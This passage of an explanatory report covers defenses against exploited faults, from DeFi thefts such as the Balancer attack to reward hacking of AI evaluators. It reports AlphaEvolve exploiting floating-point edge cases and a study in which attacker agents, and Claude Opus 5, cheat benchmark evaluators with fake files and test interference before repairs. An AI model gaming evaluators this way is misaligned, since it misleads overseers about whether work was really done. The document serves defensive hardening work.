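Rate limits reduce the loss even if nobody has found its cause. If no more than 5% of a pool's assets can leave in an hour, an attacker can't empty it in one transaction. But honest customers may also have to wait, which would be most frustrating when many want to withdraw at once. Trail of Bits also recommends time locks, which delay sensitive actions so someone can stop them.

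Alerts are less useful when the theft is fast. According to Certora, the Balancer attack began at 07:45 UTC. Rekt reports that the monitoring company Hypernative detected abnormal trades at 07:46, almost half an hour before the first public warning from PeckShield. Certora noticed the attack at 08:15, told Balancer at 09:00 that it was investigating, and identified the rounding error at 10:30. Even an alert after one minute can't stop a finished transaction, though it can protect other pools if someone can pause them.

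A pause triggered by a false alarm blocks honest customers, and anyone who steals the key that controls the pause can block them deliberately. Trail of Bits advises developers to consider emergencies when they design a system, because a system that nobody can pause or change leaves them few options during an attack.

### Protecting the evaluators of AI systems

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns that AlphaEvolve may exploit "floating-point edge cases" to get artificially high scores from the evaluator. It recommends fixing random seeds, so that the evaluator treats every candidate the same way, and testing the winners on data that the search never used.

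The guide also recommends running each program twice on the same input, checking for suspiciously short running times, and keeping the scoring code hidden from the language model. Running a program twice exposes exploits that rely on chance, but an overflow usually gives the same wrong answer both times. New data may not help if it triggers the same fault. Recalculating the winning program's score with exact or more precise arithmetic would be a better test for numeric faults.

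The guide also warns about limits enforced only by a penalty. If exceeding a limit by one unit adds 5 points and the penalty is 2, the optimizer still gains 3 points. The guide recommends a much larger penalty and, if that fails, an instruction that any solution exceeding the limit is invalid regardless of its score.

Researchers have also automated the search for weaknesses in evaluators. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first moved each evaluator to a separate workspace that the agent could not change. One AI agent, the attacker, then tried to get full marks without doing the task, and another repaired any weakness the attacker found. The attacker tried again after each repair, for up to 15 rounds. Before accepting a repair, the system checked that the repair hadn't weakened the test, that earlier honest solutions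 still passed, and that a new agent could still solve the task honestly.

The researchers used relatively weak models for the attacking and repairing agents, then tested the evaluators against stronger ones. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 on GPU code from KernelBench and on two collections of command-line tasks, Terminal Bench and SETA. Each cell gives the percentage before and after the repairs.

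| Benchmark | Cheating succeeded without access to the evaluator's code | Cheating succeeded with access | Honest attempts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, 53 tasks | 93.1%, then 0% | 98.1%, then 81.1% | 98.7%, then 98.1% |
| Terminal Bench, 102 tasks | 69.9%, then 12.1% | 99.3%, then 63.1% | 93.1%, then 91.2% |
| SETA, 155 tasks | 90.1%, then 35.1% | 98.9%, then 74.2% | 95.3%, then 90.3% |

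Moving the evaluator accounted for much of the improvement. On KernelBench, this alone reduced cheating by agents that couldn't read the evaluator's code from 93.1% to 3.1%. But agents that could read it still cheated successfully in most attempts on all three benchmarks.

Repeated repair worked better than a single repair based on a collection of attacks. On Terminal Bench, agents that could read the code had a cheating success rate of 83.3% after the single repair, compared with 63.1% after repeated repairs. The checks on each repair were also important. Without them, cheating fell a little further, to 57.5%, but only 71.2% of honest attempts passed.

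Many of the exploits Zeng and colleagues describe involved fake files or interference with the tests, not arithmetic. The results are therefore good evidence for the repair process but only indirect evidence that it would find a bad tolerance or an overflow. A version for numeric faults could give the attacking agent the list of risky operations and ask it to focus on extreme values.

### Whether these tools help attackers too

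Attackers can use the same searches. Polinski and colleagues ran a free, general-purpose fuzzer on four scientific programs and, in less than a day, found hundreds to thousands of inputs that caused crashes. They estimate that attackers could probably use at least 1–5% of these crashes to take control of the program. Setting up the fuzzer for a new program typically took only a few dozen lines of code. The tests reached 4–13% of each program's code, so many more faults may remain.

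Defenders can search for faults before release and repair them while there is still nothing to steal. They can also give their search information that an outside attacker may not have. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment on Terminal Bench, the repair process used an attacking agent that could read the evaluator's code while it looked for weaknesses. After this process, Opus 5 succeeded in 63.1% of its own attempts with access to the code. When the agent in the repair process could not read the code, Opus 5 later succeeded in 91.2% of such attempts.

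This advantage is smaller for smart contracts, whose code is public. Defenders can still search the code for faults before release, but afterwards attackers can search it with newer tools. Trail of Bits recommends updating the tests after every new kind of theft, because attackers often reuse a fault or a variation of it against other systems.

The reply is weakest for contracts already in use. *Defending the Peg* notes that developers can't repair a deployed contract unless they designed it to allow upgrades. If a new search finds a fault in an older contract, its developers may have to pause it or persuade customers to withdraw their money before an attacker finds the same fault. The attacker could also learn where to look from a public warning.
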